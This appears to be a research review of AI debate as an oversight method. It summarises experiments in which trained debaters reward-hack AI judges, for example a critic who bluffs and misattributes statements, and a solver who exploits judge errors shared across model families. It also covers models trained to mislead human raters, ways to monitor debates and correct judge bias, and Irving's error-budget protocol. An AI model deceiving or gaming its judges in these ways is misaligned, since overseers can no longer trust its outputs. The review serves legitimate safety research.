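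Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate some dishonesty from Bob because they discard everything except Alice's first answer after training. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts. Bob sees Alice's solution before he writes, so she has to produce one that survives whatever criticism he chooses. This pressure is useful as long as correct solutions survive it more often than wrong ones.

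### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Brown-Cohen and Kenton switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, to test a judge that can't solve the problems itself. In single-player training, Alice hacked this judge faster. Adding Bob's critique slowed the decline in MCC, and letting Alice reply to the critique slowed it further. Accuracy followed the same order across the three setups.

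Training under the weakened judge with the rebuttal nearly matched the accuracy that the standard judge achieved with a critique alone. The MCC declined at a similar rate in both cases but started lower with the weakened judge. The researchers therefore suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

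In the transcripts, Bob mostly bluffed when facing the weakened judge, for instance by attributing statements to Alice that she had not made, and Alice's rebuttals became accusatory in response. The debate improved her first answers even though much of the argument was dishonest, and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

A separate test suggests that the judge was one obstacle. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when the researchers rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tended to stick with its initial verdict.

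### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

In the similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to condemn every solution, but the solver's accuracy still rose throughout training. With a weak judge, the solver's final accuracy was between the single-player and ground-truth results. The weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps. The same happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly.

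Accuracy can rise under a failing judge if right answers still win more often than wrong ones. In the example table, once Bob has learned to fool the judge, Alice loses most debates, but she still wins with 20% of her right answers and only 3% of her wrong ones.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the different outcomes mainly to the difficulty of the task. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve and check most of their problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). A critic that can already find most genuine errors can improve little except by becoming more persuasive. The Google DeepMind experiment used harder problems and more capable models, and its training updated all of the model's weights.

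The word limit probably matters at least as much. Without one, Google DeepMind's critic also came to dominate, on hard problems and with a capable model. In Wells and colleagues' longer format, the critic also spoke last, and it learned to save its attack for that turn, when the solver couldn't reply. Their published curves come from a single random seed, so a repeat might look different. Running their easier problems with a tight word limit would help separate the two explanations.

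The two groups trained the critic along with the solver, but it isn't clear that this is necessary. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, training with a critic that did not learn worked no better than single-player training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result by simulating training, which took less compute. Its researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with the judge.

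On programming problems without a critic, stronger selection raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding ordinary critiques removed this effect, and selecting the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further gain. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and selection can't find a strategy that the model never produces. The simulation can show with little compute that a protocol is vulnerable, but a good result doesn't show that the protocol will still work after training.

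### Errors that fool other judges too

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested, with no opposing debater, whether tricks learned against one judge fail against another, as a developer might hope. A small Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its own verdicts. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low.

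After two rounds of training, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of favourable verdicts, the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy hardly changed, so training on the verdicts had caused it to widen.

Two judges that had taken no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. A panel of three model families that accepted an answer only if all three agreed still accepted about 65% of the wrong answers, averaged over three runs. Training directly against such a panel raised the panel's rate from 41% to 73% and the rate for a larger model outside the panel from 56% to 85%, so the solver had learned to exploit errors that the judges shared.

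Zhou also derives a limit on how much a judge can overstate a model's performance. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers it rejects. The acceptance rate is a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f, so its excess over accuracy is

(1 − a)f − am

Since f can't exceed 1, the excess can't exceed 1 − a. For a model right about 21% of the time, the limit is 79 percentage points, and the observed excess was 73.5. When the model could reason freely and started at 84% accuracy, the excess was only 8.6 points. A judge can therefore be most misleading on questions the model usually gets wrong. The formula doesn't similarly protect against a critic who gets the judge to reject correct answers.

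With a Gemma model as both solver and judge, hacking appeared in three of five otherwise identical runs, so one run without hacking is weak evidence that a protocol is safe.

A judge told to recompute each answer still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, but it accepted only about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. That judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. On programming tasks, the smallest judge did worse under this rule because its own solutions were mostly wrong. The rule therefore helps little on questions beyond the judge's ability, which are the ones that call for debate. Zhou treats debate as a separate mechanism, since an opponent might expose errors that the judge would miss.

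### When a critic gives a weak judge something to use

Before training debaters, a developer can check whether a critic helps the judge at all. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports this check on five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, using programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. Debate helped the judge in three of the pairs and did not help in the other two. In the three that improved, the judges' scores rose by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7 to 10 points.

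In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections for itself. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed in one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 82% under consultancy but only 31% under debate, where it had begun to summarise what the critic said instead. Both the critic's advantage and the judge's own checking failed in the two unsuccessful pairs, so five pairs can't show which matters more.

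In the tests on programming problems, adding a second consultant that argued for its own solution did not make consultancy perform as well as debate, which suggests that the critic contributed more than extra text. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. This result matches the preliminary Google DeepMind runs with a standard judge, but not the runs where a weakened judge faced a trained critic. A rebuttal may help only once the critic has learned to mislead.

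These models received no training, so the check measures only the starting point. Training could make a critic more persuasive without making it better at finding errors, and a judge who merely repeats the critique would then be easy to exploit. It therefore makes sense to repeat both measurements during training.

### What carries over to human judges

All the judges in these training experiments were AI models. Debaters would have the same incentive to exploit a stable bias in human judges, because the incentive comes from the reward and not from the kind of judge. Asking debaters to be honest probably won't be enough when honesty lowers their reward.

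We can't infer the size of the effects in people from these results. A 100-word limit might not protect them, they might deteriorate at a different rate, and debate might recover more or less than 45%. Even among AI judges, debate doesn't consistently help. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges no instructions about what to believe, reading debates raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance.

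Most training verdicts would still come from a model that predicts human opinions, and debaters might exploit mistakes that the model makes but no person would. A person reading the transcripts could catch these exploits more easily than ones that also fool people.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training teaches models to mislead human judges. They trained models without an opponent on automatic stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to check the answers under time limits. After training, people accepted 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers about long texts and 18 points more of the wrong programs. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute much of this to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy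 to hack. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The figures are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how quickly models would learn to fool people during training.

### What to monitor during training

The most useful precaution is for the developer to keep a set of questions with known answers out of training, regularly run debates on them, and compare the judge's verdicts with the known answers.

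| Measurement | Warning sign | Who is probably exploiting the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's reward and accuracy | Reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls | Alice |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | The share rises | Alice |
| Right answers the judge rejects | The share rises | Bob |
| Win rate by role | Bob wins nearly every debate, even against right answers | Bob |
| Length of critiques | Critiques keep growing or press against the limit | Bob |
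| Length of the judge's assessments | They shrink and repeat one side's argument | Either |

No single measurement is enough to detect whether debaters are exploiting the judge. Wells and colleagues found that accuracy can keep rising while a critic hacks the judge. Answer length can also mislead, because the wrong answers that fooled the judge in Zhou's main experiment became shorter on average after training.

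Both debaters may still be changing even when the win rate is steady. To check for this, Brown-Cohen and Kenton matched each debater against earlier and later versions of its opponent. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training, and Alice after about 40%, when her accuracy also levelled off.

Developers should watch small datasets especially closely. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained on a fifth of their problems, the single-player runs went through the same stages faster and ended with worse held-out accuracy. They think this is because one weakness in the judge works on many different questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If so, a few exploitable questions could teach a model to exploit the judge on the rest.

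For questions without known answers, a developer can still track win rates by role and length and repeat the test of moving jargon from one side to the other. If the side given the jargon wins more often as training proceeds, debaters have more to gain from using it.

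## Adjust the judging procedure for errors already known

A designer who knows about a bias can change the judging procedure so that debaters gain less from it. The remedies come mostly from courtrooms, forecasting and fact-checking. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from judges whose debaters or advisers had no chance to adapt, whereas debaters in training keep adapting to whatever procedure they face.

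### Show each debate in both orders

The simplest correction is to balance speaking order, so that half the judges hear the true side first and half hear it second. Suppose 60% of judges would pick the true side if order had no effect, and speaking first adds 11 points whichever side is true. The true side then wins 71% of verdicts when it speaks first and 49% when it speaks second. With balanced order, the two effects cancel and it wins 60% on average. The detective debates suggest an advantage of about 11 points, if speaking order explains the whole 22-point gap in accuracy found there.

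If a jury of 101 independent judges all heard the false side first, their majority would be right about 42% of the time. Splitting them between the two orders would raise this to about 98%.

Now suppose the false answer also fits a common misconception, which costs the true side 20 points in either order.

| Biases at work | True side speaks first | True side speaks second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
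| Speaking order only | 71% | 49% | 60% |
| Speaking order and misconception | 51% | 29% | 40% |

Swapping the speaking order still cancels the 11-point effect of order, but the 20-point effect of the misconception remains because the misconception concerns the claim itself, whichever side speaks first. The true side's share is p + b − d when it speaks first and p − b − d when it speaks second, where p is its share without either error, b is the effect of order and d is the effect of the misconception. The average is p − d. A majority of 101 judges split between the two orders would now be right about 2% of the time.

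The cancellation is exact only if order helps both sides equally. A side that already wins 95% of verdicts can't gain another 11 points.

For AI judges, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* recommends judging every transcript in both orders. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that using both orders left the judges' average lean unchanged and only reduced its variance, so choosing the order at random should be enough. The two recommendations are compatible, since random order already removes the advantage from order on average, and judging both orders makes the reward less noisy but takes twice as many judgments. Human judges would remember the first reading, so each order needs different people.

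Removing the bias doesn't always improve the verdicts much. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested AI judges that rated each item ten times on a five-point scale. Compared with repeating one order, rotating the order of the options improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, all with strongly biased judges. The other four comparisons were inconclusive.

Reading both orders also helps to diagnose a judge, provided the designer records which position the judge chose as well as how often its verdict changed. As *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) points out, the rate of change doesn't show the direction of the bias. Suppose an AI judge changes its verdict in 24 of 100 debates when the order is swapped. If it chose the first speaker both times in 20 of those debates and the second speaker both times in 4, it favours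 the first speaker. A split of 12 and 12 would show no overall lean, and random error could explain it.

Some debates can't be shown to the judge in the opposite order. In the training runs by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Bob criticises a solution that Alice has already written, so he can't go first. Even when the roles are symmetrical, a debater who replies last can save an attack for the final turn. Reversing the transcript would then put the reply before the argument it answers, so the designer has to run a new debate in which the debaters swap places.

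### Checklists and attention to evidence

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, tested American trial judges and found that they often decided by intuition. In one experiment, an absurd and irrelevant demand for $10 million at a settlement conference influenced the damages judges awarded. Guthrie and colleagues suggest checklists and legal tests with several explicit factors to make judges check their first impressions.

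Their experiments measured the biases but did not test these remedies. The main evidence they offer for checklists comes from medicine, where a computerised reminder system reduced unsafe diagnostic assessments from 45.2% to 32.7%. Liu and colleagues cite the article and write that such measures have made different judges' decisions more consistent. Even if they have, the decisions may not be more accurate, because judges who all make the same mistake also agree.

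Liu and colleagues propose that debate judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a winner. The interface could withhold the verdict button until the judge has completed each step. But Guthrie and colleagues note that trial judges sometimes rely on only a few of the factors in a multifactor test, and that weighing the factors can require intuition. Debaters could also learn to tailor their arguments to the checklist. For example, if judges must confirm that each side cited evidence, a dishonest debater can cite something irrelevant.

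Asking judges to write down their reasons first has a similar purpose. The psychological evidence that Guthrie and colleagues review is mixed. Giving reasons made people better at estimating the length of the Amazon but worse at predicting which advertisements others would like. Most leaf questions in a technical debate are probably more like the first task.

Another option is to keep misleading material from the judge. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that one judge handle settlement talks and another decide the case, so the second never hears the $10 million demand. In a debate, an editor could remove empty jargon before the judge reads the transcript. But the editor would need to tell empty jargon from necessary technical language, and debaters would have a reason to exploit the editor's mistakes instead of the judge's.

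Telling judges which evidence to look for is more speculative. In the detective debates, judges who cited physical evidence were right far more often than those who didn't, but Liu and colleagues caution that this is only an association. More careful readers may both notice such evidence and reach better verdicts. Nobody has shown that instructing judges to use it helps. A proper test would give the instruction to a random half of the judges. It would also move a manipulation from one side to the other to see whether the instruction reduces its effect.

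Even a successful test could mislead a designer. Physical evidence may be a reliable sign of the correct answer in debates where nobody gains by citing it. But once judges look for it, the debater defending the false answer will learn to cite many physical details that prove little.

### Give judges AI assistance

An AI assistant can give judges evidence without telling them what to conclude. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The assistant did better than the people overall, but the main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

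People working alone were right 69.3% of the time on those sentences. When the assistant showed search results and quotations from the sources it had selected, they were right 73.3% of the time. None of the other eight kinds of assistance clearly improved accuracy.

This may be because showing the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped people when it was right but misled them when it was wrong. Showing only evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant had classified correctly, and did not measurably lower accuracy on the rest. Showing two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor misled people, possibly because the text was so long that they ignored it.

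In a later round, more practised participants did better without help, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. An assistant that showed its verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

Newer results are less favourable. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive answers. They tried two kinds of assistance. The first gave people up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. The second divided the task into parts and filled in the answers the AI system was confident about.

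Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% for groups of three people without help to 61.7% with the first method of help and 64.5% with the second. But on items where the AI model was wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first method and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. Accuracy in recognising detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% and 84.9%. The comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of these changes.

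This is a serious problem for debate, because much of a human judge's value comes from making different mistakes from an AI's. Without assistance, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two AI models. That advantage shrinks when judges adopt an assistant's errors. If the assistant also resembles the debaters, they can learn to fool it and mislead the judge through it. Neither experiment included an AI system trained to exploit the assistant.

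### Let the opponent expose the manipulation

Debaters can also try to correct a judge's bias during the debate, as when Bob tells the judge that Alice's technical terms add nothing. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell write that a judge who adjusts once someone reveals her bias could end up giving unbiased verdicts, but that debate would amplify the bias of a judge who rejects any challenge to her beliefs. They suggest that debate might work only for judges above some threshold of ability, but call this an intuition.

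In the detective debates, judges who identified the manipulated side were less likely to choose it. But nobody had warned them before they decided, so the experiment can't show that a warning from the opponent works.

Bob can also make the accusation falsely. Many judges reported bias even in the plain detective debates, so an honest Alice who needs technical terms could lose to a false accusation. A useful experiment would give some judges a justified warning, some a false one and some none. The remedy works only if justified warnings change verdicts much more than false ones do.

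To correct a judge's mistake, an opponent also has to know what the judge is thinking. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which the lay judge misunderstood the question and chose the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the mistake but didn't know about it. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. Such questions help honest debaters find misunderstandings, but they also help dishonest debaters find ones to exploit.

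### Choose and train better judges

Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the superforecasters that Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified. The superforecasters were amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept their advantage for years. Brief training in probability also made ordinary forecasters more accurate for a year or two.

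It is an open question whether the same is true of judging debates. Forecasters eventually learn what happened, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. A designer therefore needs judging skill to transfer from test questions to unfamiliar ones. Irving and Askell think the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer better than subject knowledge, and they call for experiments to test this.

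Judges may not learn the skill from experience alone. Guthrie and colleagues found no relation between trial judges' years of service and their scores on a test of reflective reasoning. They suggest that judges seldom get the quick, accurate feedback needed to improve. Debate judges could get such feedback by practising on questions with known answers, preferably with debaters who use the known manipulations.

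Selecting judges has its own risks. Irving and Askell suggest comparing candidates' verdicts with those of other judges, people given more time, or experts. A designer who favors candidates for agreeing with the majority may pick people who share its misconceptions. A judge can also score well on ordinary debates despite a weakness that debaters rarely used before training. It makes sense to select judges for small biases as well as high accuracy, and then to test them on new debates, because the best scores on any test are partly due to luck.

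### Correct the verdict statistically

A designer who knows the size of a bias can subtract it. To correct for the 11-point advantage of speaking first, she could lower the first speaker's reward by 0.11 and raise the second's by the same amount. The true side would then receive 0.60 on average in either order, without a second reading.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate it uses. Suppose a panel has heard a debate in both orders, and 58% of its members choose the side that uses one of the four manipulations from the detective debates. Subtracting the estimated shift of 8.6 points leaves 49.4%, so that side loses. But the estimate's 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the corrected share could be anywhere from 43.8% to 55.1%. Because that range includes 50%, the correction can't settle who should win a debate this close.

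Debaters can also make the estimate out of date. If a program detects jargon and lowers the reward for it, a debater may find a style that impresses judges just as much but that the program doesn't detect. Or Bob might press Alice for technical details so that she incurs the penalty. The designer would have to keep measuring the bias during training, using debates with known answers.

Researchers have modelled some human biases when inferring people's preferences from their choices, such as the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. There is much less research on correcting the verdicts of debate judges. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists how to correct for biases in human feedback as an open question.

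### Let judges abstain

Judges who can't decide could declare a tie or pass the debate to a slower process. Irving and Askell argue that delaying a potentially catastrophic decision is usually safe, though not always the best choice.

Abstention needs a good signal of when a verdict is unreliable. Jain and colleagues used the AI system's confidence. The system's answers were right 87.7% of the time, and handing the least certain ones to groups of people raised accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the groups also saw the system's evidence. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same data on which they measured these gains, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

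The method did not work reliably on other tasks. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of judgement. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. A perfect rule for choosing between people and one of the models would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but the confidence scores didn't reveal enough of the errors.

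A judge's own confidence has the same weakness, because people can be certain of a misconception. For a known bias, the designer can check more directly by reversing the order or moving the manipulation to the other side and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it does, she can record a tie. This test would not catch the judge who thinks 57 is prime, because the verdict would stay the same.

Ties also give a losing debater a reason to confuse the judge. Suppose the false side wins 30% of debates, and each side receives 0.5 for a tie. If the false side can turn half its losses into ties by being confusing, its average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.475. Sending undecided debates to a longer review with a definite outcome reduces this incentive, provided the reviewers don't share the first judge's bias.

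### The experiments UK AISI wants

The Alignment Project, a research fund led by UK AISI, lists systematic human error among its priorities. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda assumes that an AI model has more knowledge than the people rating its outputs, who may have help from weaker AI systems, and that the quality of those outputs can in principle be known. The agenda calls for experiments on eight questions, most of which already have some related evidence.

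| Question for an experiment | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Does it help to weight ratings by confidence? | Carro and colleagues found a gain too small to distinguish from chance |
| Does it help to pool several raters' answers? | Voting added about one point in the same experiment |
| Should raters discuss their answers first? | Discussion did not improve human accuracy there |
| Is more time for reflection worth having fewer ratings? | Guthrie and colleagues recommend more time for trial judges but did not test it |
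| Do surface features such as tone reveal whether an expert AI system is trustworthy? | Style misled judges in the debates by Liu and colleagues |
| Does questioning the AI system help, and which questions work best? | People who questioned a consultant did not become more accurate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues |
| How should raters use weaker AI assistants? | Jain and colleagues found a temporary benefit, while Shi and colleagues found fewer corrections of AI errors |
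| Can people tell who is right when a second copy of the AI system points out flaws? | Reading debates improved human accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues |

The first four questions are about whether changing the ratings produces a better-aligned model. The evidence in the table covers only the judges' accuracy, usually over one or a few sessions. To answer those questions, researchers would have to train models on the adjusted ratings and compare the results with known answers. This would also show whether the models learn to get around the adjustment.

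### Biases nobody has found

All these remedies depend on someone having found the bias. A designer can't reverse a feature, put it on a checklist or estimate its size if she hasn't noticed it. Training and assistance may also reduce biases she hasn't noticed, but she would have no measurement to confirm it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore treats errors in known places separately from errors in unknown places.

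Correcting the known biases may also help less than one would expect from how many there are. Suppose a judge has five biases, each worth 8 points to a debater who can exploit only one per debate. If the designer removes four, the debater can still gain 8 points from the fifth. Training rewards the debater for finding it, and the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that optimisation pressure will similarly concentrate errors in AI-generated research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

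## Guard against errors whose location is unknown

A designer who doesn't know where a judge goes wrong may still be able to estimate how often she does. Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the 2018 debate proposal, built on this idea in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025). He assumes a limit on the judge's errors and gives the debater who attacks a claim a limited right to overrule her. The 2025 proposal is a short sketch, and there appear to be no published tests of it with people or trained debaters.

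### The error budget

Irving starts from a computation that would be safe with an error-free judge but isn't safe with a real one. He then assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, measured using a distribution μ that gives each question a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If there are 10,000 questions of equal weight and ε is 0.001, the judge is wrong on at most 10 of them, and the designer doesn't have to know which ones.

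A judge's answers can vary, so we count her as wrong on a question when her most likely answer is wrong. The budget doesn't have to cover random errors or errors the designer already knows about.

To use the assumption, a designer can either rebuild the computation so that a few wrong answers don't change its result, or keep the computation and change the rules of debate, as Irving's proposal does.

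### Bob may overrule the judge

In this version of debate, Alice argues for a claim and Bob attacks it:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions with a total weight of at most ε.
2. Alice and Bob debate until they reach a leaf question.
3. If the question is outside Bob's set, the judge answers it. If it is in his set, Bob gives any answer he likes, true or false.
4. That answer settles the debate.

Under the usual rules, Alice could win with the false claim that there are three primes from 50 to 57, because the judge wrongly accepts 51 and 57 as prime. Under the new rules, Bob puts "Is 57 prime?" in his set, steers the debate to that question and answers no. The designer doesn't need to know about the judge's mistake, because Bob knows about it and has a reason to correct it.

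The same reasoning applies to any false claim. The judge's errors have a total weight of at most ε, so Bob can put all of them in his set and replace them with correct answers. The computation then uses only correct answers, so by assumption it rejects the claim. Irving's result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, and he leaves open what happens when they can handle only sets of errors that have a short description.

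Bob must also know where the judge is wrong. If both debaters are copies of a model that shares the judge's misconception, Bob won't think of overruling her.

### What a true claim has to survive

Bob can also use his right against true claims. If Alice correctly says that 53 is the only prime from 50 to 57, Bob can put "Is 53 prime?" in his set and answer no. Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds up no matter which answers Bob changes within his limit.

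We can work out how much tolerance is enough. Let E be the set of questions the judge gets wrong and R the set Bob chooses. After Bob's changes, an answer can differ from the correct one only if the question is in E or in R. The total weight of those questions is

μ(E ∪ R) ≤ μ(E) + μ(R) ≤ ε + ε = 2ε

Alice can always defend a true claim if it survives changes to any set of correct answers with a total weight of up to 2ε. A tolerance of 2ε is not always necessary, because ε is enough when none of the judge's errors affect the claim.

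#### An example with 10,000 questions

With 10,000 equally weighted questions and ε = 0.001, Bob can rewrite 10 answers. Suppose Alice has several separate lines of support for a true claim, each enough to establish it. Bob can break 10 of these lines by rewriting one answer in each, so at least one survives if she has 11.

That calculation assumes that the judge answers all the relevant questions correctly. If she is already wrong on 10 of them, her mistakes could break 10 lines and Bob could break another 10, so Alice needs 21 lines to be sure of winning.

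| ε | Answers Bob can rewrite | Lines needed if the judge makes no relevant errors | Lines needed to be sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| 0.003 | 30 | 31 | 61 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 101 | 201 |

The lines must not share any leaf questions. If all 21 rely on the same premise, Bob can defeat them by rewriting one answer.

Long lines are as easy to break as short ones. If each line needs 200 correct leaf answers, 21 separate lines use 4,200 of the 10,000 questions. At an error rate of 1%, Alice would need 201 lines and 40,200 questions, but only 10,000 exist. The earlier claim that a program handles all 200 types of input safely has only one such line, so Bob can always defeat it, even when it is true.

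Claims that depend on a majority withstand errors better. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. Bob would have to change 17 answers to remove the majority, so the claim survives his 10 changes. To survive 20 changes, it would need the support of 70 papers. If only 50 supported it, one change would overturn it.

Overruling therefore prevents some false claims from winning but also rejects some true ones. A designer could hold one debate on a claim and another on its negation. If the assumption about ε holds, the false one can't win, so a win for either is good evidence that it is true. If neither wins, the procedure gives no verdict.

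#### One misconception can use up the budget

The calculation allows for the judge's errors to be in the worst possible places, as long as their total weight stays within ε, so it doesn't assume that the errors are independent. But one misconception can cause many errors at once, and ε has to cover all of them.

Suppose the 10,000 questions are whether each number from 1 to 10,000 is prime. The judge who calls an odd number prime unless it appears in her multiplication tables would be wrong on about 3,750 of them. A budget that large would let Bob overrule her on more than a third of all questions, and few true claims would survive. If μ instead covered everything people ordinarily ask, questions about whether a large number is prime would be so rare that the same misconception would use almost none of the budget.

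### Choose the distribution

The effect of the budget depends heavily on μ, and Irving warns that the protocol is misleading until someone specifies μ. He contrasts the natural distribution, which is the mix of questions people ordinarily receive, with the induced distribution, which is the mix of leaf questions that trained debaters bring to the judge.

In the example with 10,000 questions, suppose debaters learn to make each of the judge's 10 bad questions 500 times more likely than in the natural distribution. Each rises from 0.01% to 5% of leaf questions, and together they rise from 0.1% to 50%. A judge who is right on 99.9% of questions from the natural distribution is then wrong in half of all debates. In general, if debaters make no question more than k times more likely, the judge's error rate can rise by at most a factor of k.

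Bob's budget has to use the same distribution as the assumption about the judge's errors. If the designer measured the errors on the natural distribution but the budget on the induced one, Bob couldn't overrule the judge on even one of the 10 bad questions, because each would weigh 5%, or 50 times his budget. He could overrule her on 19 of the other questions, but she is already right on those.

#### The natural distribution

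If the natural distribution is used for both, Bob can overrule the judge on all 10 bad questions, which have a total weight of exactly 0.1%. False claims then fail no matter which questions the debaters steer toward, because asking a question more often doesn't change its weight.

This guard can prevent Alice from establishing true claims about unusual subjects. Suppose a debate on a narrow technical topic could reach any of 2,000 leaf questions, which together make up 0.01% of the questions people ordinarily ask. With a budget of 0.1%, Bob can overrule the judge on all 2,000, and Alice can't establish anything on that topic. Bob could also overrule the judge on every question that contains some rare phrase, so he should have no control over the wording of leaf questions.

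People are also unlikely to agree on what the natural distribution of questions is. AI safety experts ordinarily receive very different questions than members of the public do, and nobody has a complete record of either set.

#### The induced distribution

The induced distribution is easier to observe, because a developer can run the trained debaters and record the leaf questions they reach. It also protects true claims better. If the distribution consisted only of the 2,000 technical questions, all equally likely, Bob could overrule the judge on only two of them.

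But the designer now has to assume that the judge is wrong on at most two of these 2,000 questions. This assumption is much stronger because the debaters helped select the questions and may have learned to look for her mistakes. The induced distribution also changes whenever the debaters do. A new value of ε would alter which arguments win, and therefore which questions come up, so the designer would have to measure the distribution again after further training.

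Either distribution has to cover the wording of questions as well as their subject. In a comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley notes that people's chance of error depends on tiredness, skill, the difficulty of the task and whether someone is manipulating them. He expects some of these factors to cause mostly random errors, but manipulation to cause directed ones. A judge might answer a plainly worded leaf question correctly and get the same question wrong when Alice adds jargon. These count as two different questions in the error budget, and the natural distribution may contain very few with added jargon.

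### Store a copy of Bob

Bob has to choose his set before Alice commits to an argument. If he could wait to see which of her 11 lines she chose, he would need to rewrite only one answer. But a list of decisions about every possible question is far too long to write down.

Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters have seen the main question but before they start to argue. Whenever the debate reaches a leaf question, the protocol asks Cliff whether to overrule the judge, then restores him to his saved state so he can't remember earlier questions or adapt to the course of the debate. Cliff works like the full list, except that he produces each entry only when the debate reaches that question.

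Alice and the later Bob can both predict Cliff's decisions, so Alice can look for a line of support that avoids the questions Cliff would take from the judge. A true claim with enough separate lines of support survives in this way.

#### The origin in cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues introduced the questioning of a saved copy in their 2019 experiments to deal with ambiguity, because dishonest debaters kept changing what they meant. In one physics debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water in the tub spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub would spill over only if the total displacement increased, and it doesn't.

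Under their cross-examination rule, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling, and if it says the air is included, she attacks the claim that displacement increases. She can ask the same question several times and show the judge any contradictory answers.

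Barnes and colleagues could not copy their human debaters. One substitute was to return to the earlier round and replay the debate whenever someone's answer seemed to depend on what had happened since. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are too long to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano caution in *Debate update* that this result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

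#### What a reset has to include

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of restoring an AI system to an earlier state. For a reset to work, the system's answer afterwards must depend only on what it had seen by the restored point. This guarantee fails if the system can write to storage that the reset doesn't cover, such as a file it can read later. The paper doesn't test Irving's protocol.

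The saved state also has to include the source of the system's random choices. Language models often sample their answers, so Cliff might overrule the judge on a question in one run and accept her answer in the next. If every run used the same random numbers, the same input would always produce the same decision.

### Check how often Cliff overrules

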